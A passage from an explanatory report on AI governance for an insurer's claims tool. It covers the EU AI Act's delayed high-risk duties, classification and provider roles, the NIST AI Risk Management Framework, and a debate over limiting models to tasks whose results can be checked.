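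None of these three articles applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. An amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that it keeps up to date, shows that only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by October. The amending law also softened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Companies must take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, but they no longer have to ensure that staff do.

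The insurer's tool may not be high-risk. The insurance part of Annex III, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and adding up a claim is neither. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on the classification, which Lehtmets summarized for insurers. But the law firm William Fry points out that under these guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. If the insurer also used the system to set health premiums, the duties for high-risk systems would probably cover the claims work too.

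The insurer could also be both provider and deployer. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that a deployer, or a company that modifies a system, can become its provider. An insurer that builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model would therefore probably have to produce the accuracy figures itself.

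The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the insurer, mapping means describing the task and the people it affects, measuring means testing under conditions like those of actual use, and managing includes having a way to switch the system off. Governing means deciding who is responsible for each of the other three. The framework fits the six steps well, but it leaves the organization to set the acceptable error rate.

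### Whether to use models only for checkable tasks

Some people would use models only where someone or something can check the result, because a deployer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't measure an error rate, find out whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, or notice when a new version is worse. Fluent prose makes this ignorance easy to overlook. Models have also improved fastest on checkable tasks, where training can reward correct results.

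However, the rule would exclude much valuable work. Beckett (2026) gives the example of running large computer systems. An engineer may spend hours moving data between servers, the results may take much longer to appear, and almost nobody except the on-call engineers can judge whether the decision was right that day. They are the most expensive people who could judge it, and even they don't fully understand the system. Companies still let engineers make such decisions. Requiring a check on every decision a model makes would hold it to a standard that human experts don't meet either.

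This is a strong objection, but ten claims adjusters have different blind spots, and a colleague or a customer may notice when one of them is wrong. One model that handles all 10,000 files can repeat the same misjudgment in every file of a certain kind. People also have track records, while a model's track record may not apply to its next version.

The rule works better as a limit on what a model may do unattended. It shouldn't stop people from using a model for story ideas, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, or for a second opinion on a decision they can make themselves. Deployers can also record a model's judgments and score them once the outcomes are known, even if that takes a year.

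Parts of a task can often be checked even when the final answer can't. An insurer may never find out whether a particular claim was fraudulent, so it shouldn't withhold a payment because a model labels the claim as fraud. But the model can point out that an invoice on page 12 is dated before the accident on page 3. A claims adjuster can confirm this in a minute, then ask the claimant for an explanation.
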